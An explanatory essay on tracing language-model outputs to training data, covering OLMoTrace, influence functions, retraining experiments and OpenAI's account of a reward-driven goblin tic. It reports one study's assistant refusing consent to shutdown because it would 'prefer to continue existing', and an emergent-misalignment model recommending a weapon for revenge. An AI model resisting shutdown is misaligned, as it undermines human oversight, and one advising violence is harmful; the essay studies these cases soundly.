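The whole line occurs in the post-training data. Liu (2025), in *Going beyond open data*, concludes that the model could easily have learned it by memorization. That is possible, but as with the verb tenses, the match doesn't prove that the model memorized the line. A model that had learned to do the calculation would write the same line.

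OLMoTrace's most useful find helped explain a false statement. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, but its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the August date in post-training examples, and Liu reports that Ai2 then removed such dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model. The explanation is convincing because little else in the training text would lead a model to give that date as its own cutoff. Comparing answers before and after the removal would have tested the explanation properly.

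For other false statements, the search finds no document that explains the error. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, describes asking Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself. The model wrote, falsely, that he had co-founded the company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. The documents in the panel had nothing to do with him. One, about someone else, matched on the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in". That document might have contributed to the wording, but it can't explain why the model named those two companies.

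### Matches are not causes

Liu and colleagues warn that the matching documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect on the LM output". They chose exact matching because they assumed that documents sharing wording with an answer are likely to have influenced it. Influence functions are meant to estimate that effect directly, but they judged that this would take too much computation for trillions of tokens.

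The Space Needle sentence is an example of this difficulty. The training text contains at least ten copies of it, so deleting any one of them would probably not change the output, as in the poisoning case.

Short matches also turn up by chance. Barmina and colleagues ran the same search on sentences that came from outside the training text and that no model had written. The longest match averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens. The phrase about the software engineer is eight words long, which is about what one would expect by chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes OLMoTrace as a way of identifying memorised content and gives an answer about the singer Celine Dion as an example. The matched spans in that answer include "Her career took off when she won the 1988", but a match this short is weak evidence of memorisation.

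Longer matches are much better evidence than short ones. Barmina and colleagues cite a test in which OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen 10-token passages about 24% as often as passages from its training text. For 50-token passages, the rates were 0.02% for unseen text and 0.74% for training text, so chance could explain only a small share of the matches.

Their experiment suggests that matches of that length are rare in ordinary use. They sampled thousands of continuations from three models without post-training, including Olmo 3 32B, and searched each model's training text. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, 0.4% to 0.9% of the continuations contained a match of at least 50 tokens. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, 9.0% to 13.6% did. With no prompt, 41.4% of Olmo 3's continuations did, mostly because it wrote out coding exercises and other code that occurs many times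 in its training text. Chat models may behave differently from the three models tested.

### When the wording changes

Exact matching can also miss a true source. If a model copies a passage but replaces a word in the middle, the match breaks into two shorter ones, and each may occur in many other documents.

Computer code makes a good test because programmers often rename variables without changing what the code does. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) cut fragments out of known source files, replaced some of the repeated names with random strings, and then searched for the original among 100,000 files. Their score is 100% if the true source always comes first in the results, 50% if it is always second, and so on.

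OLMoTrace scored 26.1% on fragments of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable, and 44.3% on fragments of 60 tokens, about six lines of code. The researchers' own system scored 10.5% on the shorter fragments and 89.6% on the longer ones. It picks 100 candidates by comparing numerical summaries of the code, then ranks them by how many short runs of characters they share with the fragment, so renaming a variable removes only a few of these matches. Even at 480 tokens, OLMoTrace scored only 67.3%, compared with 99.3% for the researchers' system.

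The gap may be slightly overstated, because the figures for the new system seem to come from a mix of renamed and unchanged fragments. But its score falls only a few points as the renaming gets heavier, so the mix can't explain a 45-point gap. The fragments also came directly from the files, with simulated edits. Code that a model rewrites more freely would be harder to trace with either system.

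### Tracing facts instead of phrases

Someone checking an answer often wants to know where a fact came from, whatever the wording. Methods for finding the source are hard to test on real text, where the same fact may occur in thousands of places. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) therefore had language models write FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They then trained nine small open models further on these articles and on rewritten versions of them. After that, they asked each model short questions whose answers were in the articles, and tested whether various methods could find the right article from the model's response.

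To remove easy clues, the researchers wrote an "anti-document" for every article, with the same subject and much of the same wording but without the facts needed to answer the questions. If an article named the designer of an invented bridge, the anti-document would describe the same bridge but omit or change the designer's name. A method that only looks for similar text should rank both documents highly. The researchers also disguised the questions, for example by surrounding them with irrelevant text or asking for the fact indirectly.

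Each score below is the percentage of responses for which the top ten results included the right article or a rewrite that kept its facts, averaged over the nine models.

| How the question was asked | Best text search | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| With content words replaced | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Among irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
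| Indirectly | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The first column is a generous estimate because it uses the best of eleven search methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question. Most of those methods compare meaning. MinHash, the one that compares wording, found the right article at most 0.1% of the time, about as often as ten random picks would. That figure covers the two models for which Li and colleagues report every method's scores in the main comparison.

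Li and colleagues didn't test OLMoTrace, which might not do as badly. MinHash estimates how much of their combined wording two texts share, so an answer of a few words gets a low score against any full article, including the right one. An exact search could find a distinctive answer, such as an unusual name, but it would return every article that contained the name and miss any answer the model had paraphrased.

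Li and colleagues trained the ranker in the second column on responses whose source articles they knew, using features of the text and the language model's activations, with the anti-documents as examples of wrong answers. They then tested it on articles it hadn't been trained to match. It missed the right article for more than four in five of the indirect questions. Finding sources in ordinary training text would be harder, because nobody has a large set of answers with known sources to train a ranker on, and the search would cover billions of documents instead of a few thousand articles and their variants.

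Li and colleagues also warn that a high rank doesn't prove that a document caused an answer. Their set-up comes closer to showing causes than OLMoTrace does, because a model could hardly reproduce an invented fact without training on some version of the article. But each model trained on several versions, and finding any of them counts as a success, so the score doesn't show which one the model learned the fact from.

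## Which training sentences taught a model its grammar and facts

Li and colleagues could check their rankings because they knew which articles the facts came from. For ordinary pretraining text, researchers mostly rely on influence functions, which estimate the effect of deleting a training example without retraining the model. Statisticians have used them since the 1970s, and researchers now apply them to language models with billions of weights. In late 2026, two groups checked the estimates by removing sentences from the training data and retraining small models.

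### Estimating the effect of a deletion

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the influence of a training example $z$ on an output $z'$ as

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the penalty that training reduces. Its gradient, $\nabla L$, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Each training sentence pushes the weights in the direction that lowers its own loss, and if training runs to completion, these pushes cancel out. Deleting $z$ removes its push, so the weights settle at different values.

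How far the weights move when a training example $z$ is deleted depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, $H$, describes this curvature, and each of its entries is the rate at which one number in the gradient changes as one weight changes. The flatter the loss, the further the weights have to move to bring the total gradient back to zero. Multiplying the gradient of the loss on $z$ by $H^{-1}$ estimates the shift in the weights, and multiplying that shift by the gradient of the output's loss gives a score for the change in the output's loss. A positive score means that deleting $z$ would make the output less likely. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the size of the predicted change but doesn't affect how the examples rank.

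Suppose a model has a single weight, which is its guess for every number in the list 2, 4 and 9, and its loss on each number is the square of the error. The best guess is the mean, 5. To predict the effect of deleting the 9, we need the gradient of its loss at 5, which is 2 × (5 − 9), or −8. The Hessian is 2 and there are three examples, so the predicted shift is

$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} \times (-8) = -1.33$$

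This puts the new mean at 3.67, but the mean of 2 and 4 is 3. Reducing the weight of the 9 gradually shows where the error comes from:

| How much the 9 counts | Predicted mean | True mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.9 | 4.87 | 4.86 |
| 0.5 | 4.33 | 4.20 |
| 0 | 3.67 | 3.00 |

The formula assumes that the mean keeps moving at the same rate as when the 9 first starts to count for less. The true mean speeds up, because the 2 and the 4 make up a growing share of the total weight. For a mean of $n$ numbers, the true shift is $n/(n-1)$ times the estimate. That is 1.5 times for three numbers and 1.000001 times for a million, so this error hardly matters for one sentence in a large corpus.

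The errors are more serious for neural networks. The derivation assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, but developers usually stop earlier, and the loss of a large network is flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. Researchers add artificial curvature to make the calculation possible. The scores then come closer to estimating how the weights would respond to a change in the data if they had to stay near their trained values, and no longer estimate the effect of retraining from scratch.

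### Shortcuts for the curvature

A model with 100 million weights has a Hessian with $10^{16}$ entries, which is far too large to store or invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods that avoid storing or inverting the full matrix. For all three, they first compressed each gradient into a much shorter vector and scaled these vectors to the same magnitude.

GradSim treats the loss as equally curved in every direction, and scores a training sentence by how closely its gradient aligns with the output's gradient.

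TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients. It measures which directions are common among the gradients of the training and test sentences, and gives those directions less weight because a direction that nearly every sentence shares is little help in telling sentences apart.

K-FAC stays closest to a standard substitute for the Hessian that never has negative curvature. It ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs, which lets it replace one huge table with the product of two small ones. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the full table would have about 350 billion entries, while the two small ones have 1.2 million in total. A variant, EK-FAC, makes another pass through the data to correct the scale of the curvature in each direction.

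### An answer about being shut down

EK-FAC was the first method to make influence functions practical for large language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous record was an image model with 300 million parameters.

One test prompt tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant does not consent, saying it would "prefer to continue existing and learning." For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked passage was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer named Hal says that it enjoys working with humans and asks why the crew cannot stay. The next was about a man facing a snake while dying of thirst in a desert. In a separate search limited to passages that shared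 vocabulary with the prompt, the top result was an account of chronic illness written as an argument between parts of the body.

The passages for a model with 810 million parameters, by contrast, shared words with the answer but little else. One was about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution, and another was about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the research, describes a general trend from shared words to shared themes as models get larger. When the researchers translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, the top English passages still influenced it, much more strongly in the larger models.

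The evidence is too weak to conclude that the model learned to resist shutdown from stories about Hal. Nobody retrained the model without the story. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining text, so they probably missed passages with higher influence scores. They also computed the scores on the pretrained model, but the answer came from an assistant after further training, and the examples or reward signals in that later stage could have contributed as much as any novel. Finally, a small share of the passages accounted for most of the influence, but no single passage contributed nearly enough to determine a sentence.

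### Removing a grammatical pattern and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on sentences whose effect they had already established. They parsed a large English corpus to find the sentences with a particular grammatical pattern. Then they trained two GPT-2-style models from the same starting weights, one on the whole corpus and one without those sentences. If only the model trained on the whole corpus preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it had presumably learned the preference from the removed sentences. A good method should then rank those sentences among the most influential.

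They did this for four patterns and for training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. With the largest set, the full model chose the right reflexive pronoun in 75% of the test pairs and the filtered model in 50%, the same as guessing. Filtering also lowered accuracy on two of the other patterns to around chance or below. It did not do so for the fourth, the use of quantifiers after "there", which is easy to learn and which the filter may not have removed completely.

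The researchers ranked the training sentences by their influence on the right version of a test sentence minus their influence on the wrong version. The table shows how many of the top ten contained the pattern. It reports the best of the three methods and includes only the test pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

| Pattern | Right and wrong version | Share of top ten | BM25 |
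|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% | about equal |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | up to 35% | lower |

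K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar on facts, while GradSim was the weakest throughout.

BM25, the search-engine formula that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents, beat all of them on reflexives with a perfect score. The two versions of the test sentence differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other amounts to searching for the word "himself". Nearly any sentence with that word contains the pattern, so BM25 could find these sentences by matching a single word, which doesn't show that it can detect which of them mattered.

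Many of the other top-ranked sentences were relevant without containing the pattern, so the remaining 70% for reflexives weren't all noise. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help because it also requires a pronoun that matches "boy". For words that need a negative, such as "ever", a relevant sentence might contain only a negation or only one of these words.

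The ranking is also limited in practice because it requires a right and a wrong version of the same sentence, and someone tracing an ordinary answer has only the answer. Ranking training sentences by their influence on the right version alone gave similar results for "there", questions and facts, but not for reflexives or words that need a negative.

### Facts and the names in them

Facts proved harder to remove from the model than grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues tested facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, using three phrasings of each. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the correct answer first for all three. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned 20.5% of the 3,221 facts whose names occurred together in at least ten sentences. For each learned fact, they then removed the sentences that contained both names, and those that contained only one name if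 it had fewer than 30,000 mentions.

The net drop in accuracy was only 3.2 percentage points, because the filtered model lost 261 facts but got others right that the full model had missed. For example, with "Warsaw" gone, it no longer competed with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. The filtered model still got about 400 of the roughly 660 facts that the full model had answered correctly.

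Some facts may have survived because the filter missed nicknames and unusual spellings. The model may be able to produce others without having seen both names in one sentence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Christoph and colleagues (2025), who also found that models recalled facts whose names never appeared together, and attributed this to guessing common answers and learning from related facts. For example, if a model has learned only a French politician's name, "Paris" would often be a correct guess for the birthplace.

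Earlier research had closely linked the facts a model learns to sentences that contain both names. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that a model's accuracy on a question rises with the number of training documents in which the relevant names occur together. In later experiments, removing or anonymising the names made models less likely to learn the facts, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), who ran one of these experiments, also found that how often names occur together doesn't fully explain which facts a model learns. And Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models tend to learn that two names go together without learning how they are related.

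The influence scores for the lost facts fit these mixed results. When K-FAC was used on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences ranked in the top ten contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both. Sentences that mention Paris without France are far more common than sentences that mention both, and they could make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a city.

Part of the 66% is probably an artefact of scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a very short text as much weight as a long one, so a lone name can dominate the score. About a fifth of the top sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." But the filter had also removed many single-name sentences, and their absence may partly explain the filtered model's failures. The researchers counted a top-ranked sentence as correct only if it contained both names, so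 the 35% in the table may understate how many sentences helped.

### Indirect evidence for grammar

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the training sentences that contain a grammatical pattern and removed other sentences that seemed to help the model learn it. They call these other sentences indirect evidence. For example, one test pair contrasts "this sketch" with "this sketches". A sentence about competing with "those products" is indirect evidence for this pair because it also has a demonstrative that agrees with its noun, but the noun is not one of those in the test.

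They studied 15 patterns using five models of the same design, each with 67 million parameters. All five were trained on the same set of about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences but started from different random weights. For each pattern and model, the researchers ranked all the sentences with EK-FAC, excluded those that matched a hand-written filter for the pattern, and took the top 60,000 of the rest, or about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the model without those sentences, keeping the starting weights and the order of the remaining text the same. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words.

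For every pattern in every model, removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the random sentences did. Averaged over the five models, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across patterns, with a median of about 12. Removing one pattern's indirect evidence lowered accuracy on the other patterns by a median of only 0.3 points, so these sentences weren't simply useful for English in general.

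Shared vocabulary explains little of this. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest did less damage. The indirect evidence shared only slightly more words with the test sentences than the random group did, but much more grammatical structure. In the 11 patterns where the researchers could measure this, the indirect evidence met some of the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random group's rate. For example, the indirect evidence for a test sentence in which "themselves" refers back to "patients" across a relative clause included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive but no relative clause.

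This appears to conflict with Sindlinger and colleagues' findings. In their experiment, removing the sentences that contained a pattern usually reduced the model to guessing. In Dai and colleagues' models, sentences that contained the pattern never made up more than 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and the median was 5.7%.

The length of the lists explains some of the difference. Most of the 15 patterns occur in fewer than 60,000 sentences of the corpus. If a pattern occurred in 6,000, even a perfect ranking could fill only 10% of a 60,000-sentence list with it. Dai and colleagues found that sentences with the pattern were over-represented near the top of the list, which is consistent with the other study, where such sentences filled many of the first ten places.

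Removing the direct examples tests whether the model can do without them when the indirect ones remain, and removing the indirect examples tests the reverse. A model may need both. It could learn from direct examples that "himself" is a reflexive, and from thousands of other sentences that pronouns match the nouns they refer to. Removing either kind would then make it choose the wrong pronoun more often.

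The choice of patterns also matters. Sindlinger and colleagues chose patterns that seemed to depend on particular words or rare sentence types, and for which indirect evidence should help less. The amount of training text made a difference too. In their models trained on 130 million tokens, closer to the size of Dai and colleagues' corpus, removing the direct examples lowered accuracy on reflexives by less than three points.

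Dai and colleagues' result has some weaknesses. For a few patterns, including agreement between "this" and its noun, the filter catches only words from the test set, so the "indirect" evidence includes the same construction with other nouns, which many linguists would call direct evidence. The largest losses came mostly from patterns that the models had barely learned, such as one on which they scored 31% before anything was removed. The test sentences also come from templates, so part of the loss may reflect the templates' odd phrasing rather than the grammar. These weaknesses don't explain why the damage exceeded that of random removal in all 75 combinations of pattern and model.

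### Evidence in a few tokens

In both studies, each sentence was short enough to score as a unit. Whole documents are harder to score because the part that teaches a fact may be only a word or two. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a four-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as a made-up function always returning a certain value, and varied how the training documents presented them.

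TRAK, which compresses gradients much as TrackStar does, ranked the right document first about 90% of the time when each fact had one document. When each fact had 50 differently worded documents, fewer than 10% of TRAK's top 50 were correct. The same change lowered EK-FAC's score from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that looked like the test question but described an irrelevant function reduced TRAK's accuracy almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout, because each function had a unique name to search for.

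Yu and colleagues traced the failures to the scores of individual tokens. A document's score usually averages over all its tokens, so a few important ones get lost among hundreds of irrelevant ones. The ordinary loss makes this worse. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

$$\nabla L = (1 - p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}$$

where $L_{\text{odds}}$ is an alternative loss based on the odds $p/(1-p)$. Suppose a document states that the function returns 7, and the model has learned this so well that it gives "7" a probability of 0.99. The factor $1-p$ is then 0.01, and the token that taught the fact has almost no effect on the document's score. A token that the model still finds surprising, such as an arbitrary name, counts for far more.

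They switched to the alternative loss and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by the simplest method, which just multiplies gradients, from 1% to 100%. The new loss also helped on an existing set of real-world facts. When the researchers deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model, accuracy on the facts fell by 8% with TRAK's original scores and by 40% with the new loss. With EK-FAC, making both changes increased the drop from 30% to 46%. The retraining result is the important one, because better word matching could also explain an improvement in finding documents that state a fact.

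Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, avoid computing a gradient for every training document. They briefly train the finished model on its own output, once to make the output more likely and once to make it less likely, then look for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two versions. This assumes that if training on a passage changes the model's loss on an output, training on the output also changes its loss on the passage. When a small model of literary texts was retrained without the passages this method selected, its loss on the output rose more than when it was retrained without those selected by BM25 or TrackStar. The test covered only four outputs.

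### Tracing a behaviour instead of a sentence

A developer who wants to know why a model flatters its users isn't interested in one flattering sentence. Influence functions need a specific output, though, and tend to pick up its incidental wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the output with a direction in the activations that represents the behaviour, such as one found by a linear probe. The formula becomes

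$$I_v(z) = \nabla f_v(x)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z)$$

where $f_v(x)$ measures how strongly the activations on prompt $x$ point along the direction $v$. The score estimates how much a training example affects the strength of the concept, whatever words the model uses to express it.

Researchers tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned models on four data sets in which half the examples were harmless, and had another language model rate the models' answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. They then ranked the training examples by Concept Influence and, separately, by ordinary influence functions, and retrained without the highest-ranked examples. Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest lowered the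 rating more on all four data sets.

When asked about revenge, a fine-tuned model recommended buying a weapon and added remarks about identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence linked it to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, most of them from the harmful half of the data.

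Kowal and colleagues also derived faster approximations. The simplest measures how strongly each training example activates the concept direction, without computing gradients. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with about 1,160 seconds for ordinary influence functions. A model fine-tuned on the 5% of a set of real conversations that this method rated safest scored the same for following instructions as one fine-tuned on the whole set, and its evil rating was 0.8 instead of 2.3. But the method sometimes failed completely when the training examples didn't resemble the behaviour. For example, wrong answers to school mathematics problems made a model more malicious, although the answers themselves don't look malicious. Detecting such examples requires estimating the effect of training on them.

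### When changing the data does not have the predicted effect

Attribution methods' predictions don't always match the results of retraining, partly because some methods simplify the training algorithm. These methods follow the weights through every step of training instead of relying on the finished model, but they assume that each step follows only the current gradient. Most language models are trained with AdamW, which also uses running averages of earlier gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting error by skipping one example at one step and repeating the rest of the training. For a fine-tuned Llama model with about a billion parameters, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was at most 0.33. Accounting for AdamW raised it to between 0.28 and 0.67,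 depending on step size. The estimates became less accurate with larger steps and with more training after the example, so sentences from early in a long pretraining run are especially hard to assess.

A score for a small change may also not apply to a large one. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that removing a document, slightly changing its weight and replacing the whole mixture of training data are different changes, so evidence about the effect of one doesn't establish the effect of the others. They describe a study by Coalson and colleagues (2025) that used influence scores to look for the sources of toxic output in a small model. Dropping the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores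 had mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead penalised about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared several ways of changing the same fine-tuning examples. They wanted models to decline questions that have no reliable answer, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world. For four open models, they ranked the examples by their influence on this behaviour. One example rated helpful paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional. They then deleted the top or bottom 2.5% of the ranked examples, or doubled their weight. Neither change reliably moved the behaviour in the predicted direction,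 and sometimes it moved the opposite way.

They then kept the selected questions and rewrote the responses. The models declined more often when the new responses declined to answer, and less often when the new responses gave an answer. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a much smaller effect. Although the scores were a poor guide to what the original responses had contributed, they had evidently found questions that mattered for the behaviour. A developer could use such a ranking to choose which examples to rewrite, but it wouldn't show that the model declines a question because of what those examples originally taught it.

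## The goblin habit in ChatGPT

Influence functions and text searches look for text that taught the model something. In reinforcement learning, a model also learns from scores on its own answers, and these scores can teach it a habit that isn't in any training text. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models to one of these scores.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression only weakly connected to what the conversation needs. Identifying one requires comparing its frequency with a baseline, such as how often people use the expression when writing for similar purposes, or how often an earlier model used it.

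### From user complaints to one personality

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for specific tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can rise by 175% and still be rare, and OpenAI didn't find the increases especially alarming.

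The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT offered several personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", accounted for 66.7% of its goblin mentions but only 2.5% of its responses. Selecting Nerdy added a system prompt with instructions to be playful and "unapologetically nerdy".

Suppose that 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions. The 2,500 Nerdy responses would contain 200 of them, or 8 per hundred responses. The other 97,500 would contain 100, or about 0.1 per hundred. The ratio between the two rates is the same whatever the totals:

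$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI argues that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. That is reasonable, but the concentration in Nerdy is only a correlation. People who choose Nerdy may ask more about fantasy games, and a prompt that demands playful language would probably produce more creature metaphors in any model. Neither explains why the habit seemed to grow from one release to the next. That growth made OpenAI suspect the training.

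### The reward that favoured goblins

In this kind of training, the model writes several responses to the same task, called rollouts, and a reward signal gives each one a score. The algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more probable. OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm it used, but in a common one called GRPO, the size of the change depends on a rollout's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four rollouts score 6, 5, 5 and 4, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The advantage applies to every token in the rollout, whether or not the token affected the score. If the best rollout calls a software bug a goblin, "goblin" becomes more probable too.

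OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the rollouts with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. A reward unaffected by these words should do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21 (16 of 21), and a fair coin comes up heads 16 or more times in 21 tosses only 1.3% of the time.

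Comparing rollouts for the same task controls for the task, but the rollouts can still differ in other ways. One that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the playfulness may have raised its reward. One test would be to replace only the word "goblin" with a plainer one and score the response again, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. The habit could have grown whether the word or the playfulness raised the reward, because training reinforces every token of a high-scoring response.

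Human judges seem to give models word habits in a similar way. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on human feedback use certain words considerably more than models without that training. In an experiment, people preferred texts with many of these words.

### How the habit spread

The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned them with and without the prompt during training, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate rose from 1% to 4% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. One would expect this if the reward changed weights that the model uses under every personality. But something else in the same training run could have raised both rates, and only a second run without the Nerdy reward would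 rule that out.

The rates for finished models rose much less evenly. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* cites an OpenAI chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, and they fell under Efficient and Professional. If the default rate rose because of the Nerdy reward, most of the effect had faded or been offset by other training before the model reached users.

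OpenAI describes a loop that could strengthen the habit. The reward favours playful responses, and some of these contain goblins, so goblins become more common in the model's rollouts during training. Developers then reuse some rollouts as example responses for fine-tuning, which makes "goblin" even more probable. A new model fine-tuned on these examples can pick up the habit even if no reward favours it.

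OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The loop could therefore have reinforced the habit through these examples, but OpenAI doesn't report training a model without them, so how much the loop contributed is unknown.

### What the fixes showed

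OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of goblins and gremlins dropped. This intervention changed the prompt, not the training. The drop confirms that the Nerdy setting was producing many of the mentions, as the 66.7% figure already suggested.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so the Nerdy prompt can't have been the only cause. The increase is consistent with the loop. But GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the old reward may have affected it directly as well as through the examples.

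OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training examples with creature words. These changes would test its explanation, but the April account includes no results from a model trained after both. Even if such a model mentions fewer goblins, it won't be clear which change was responsible.

OpenAI added an instruction to the developer's prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The model must not talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI also published a command that launches Codex without the instruction, so anyone can compare the model's output with and without it. Goblins continued to appear in ChatGPT. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026), published in May, quotes "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin" and other lines from a conversation about a presentation.

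### What outsiders could and couldn't check

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post published just before OpenAI's account, investigated the habit from outside by giving five GPT models several short prompts, ten times each. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G. The three newest models never mentioned goblins when asked what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The author took the results as evidence against reward training as the cause, and slightly favoured the explanation that the habit is a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

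The test had little chance of detecting the habit. Most of the prompts asked for a single word, while the habit appeared in metaphors in longer answers. It was also rare outside Nerdy. If one response in a thousand mentions a goblin, the chance that any of ten responses mentions one is only about 1%.

Outsiders with more data could confirm that the habit existed. The same post says that LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, found evidence of it in its own traffic. But only OpenAI has the reward scores, the rollouts, the fine-tuning data and the breakdown by personality, so all the evidence linking the habit to the Nerdy reward comes from OpenAI.

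Even searching all of the pretraining text wouldn't have found that link, because the reward was a number attached to text that the model wrote during later training. The metaphor surely comes from pretraining. Engineers have long blamed gremlins for unexplained faults, and a commenter on the blog post quotes an early Unix manual in which a gnome in the system gathers the characters that the user types. A tool like OLMoTrace could find such passages, which would help explain how the model can write goblin metaphors, but not why it wrote them 78 times as often under one personality.

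Searching the fine-tuning data would get closer to the cause of the habit, but anyone who stopped there could miss an earlier cause. If OpenAI is right about the feedback loop, the goblin examples in that data helped cause GPT-5.5's habit, and they were in the data because an earlier model already had the habit.

### Removing the rewarded responses

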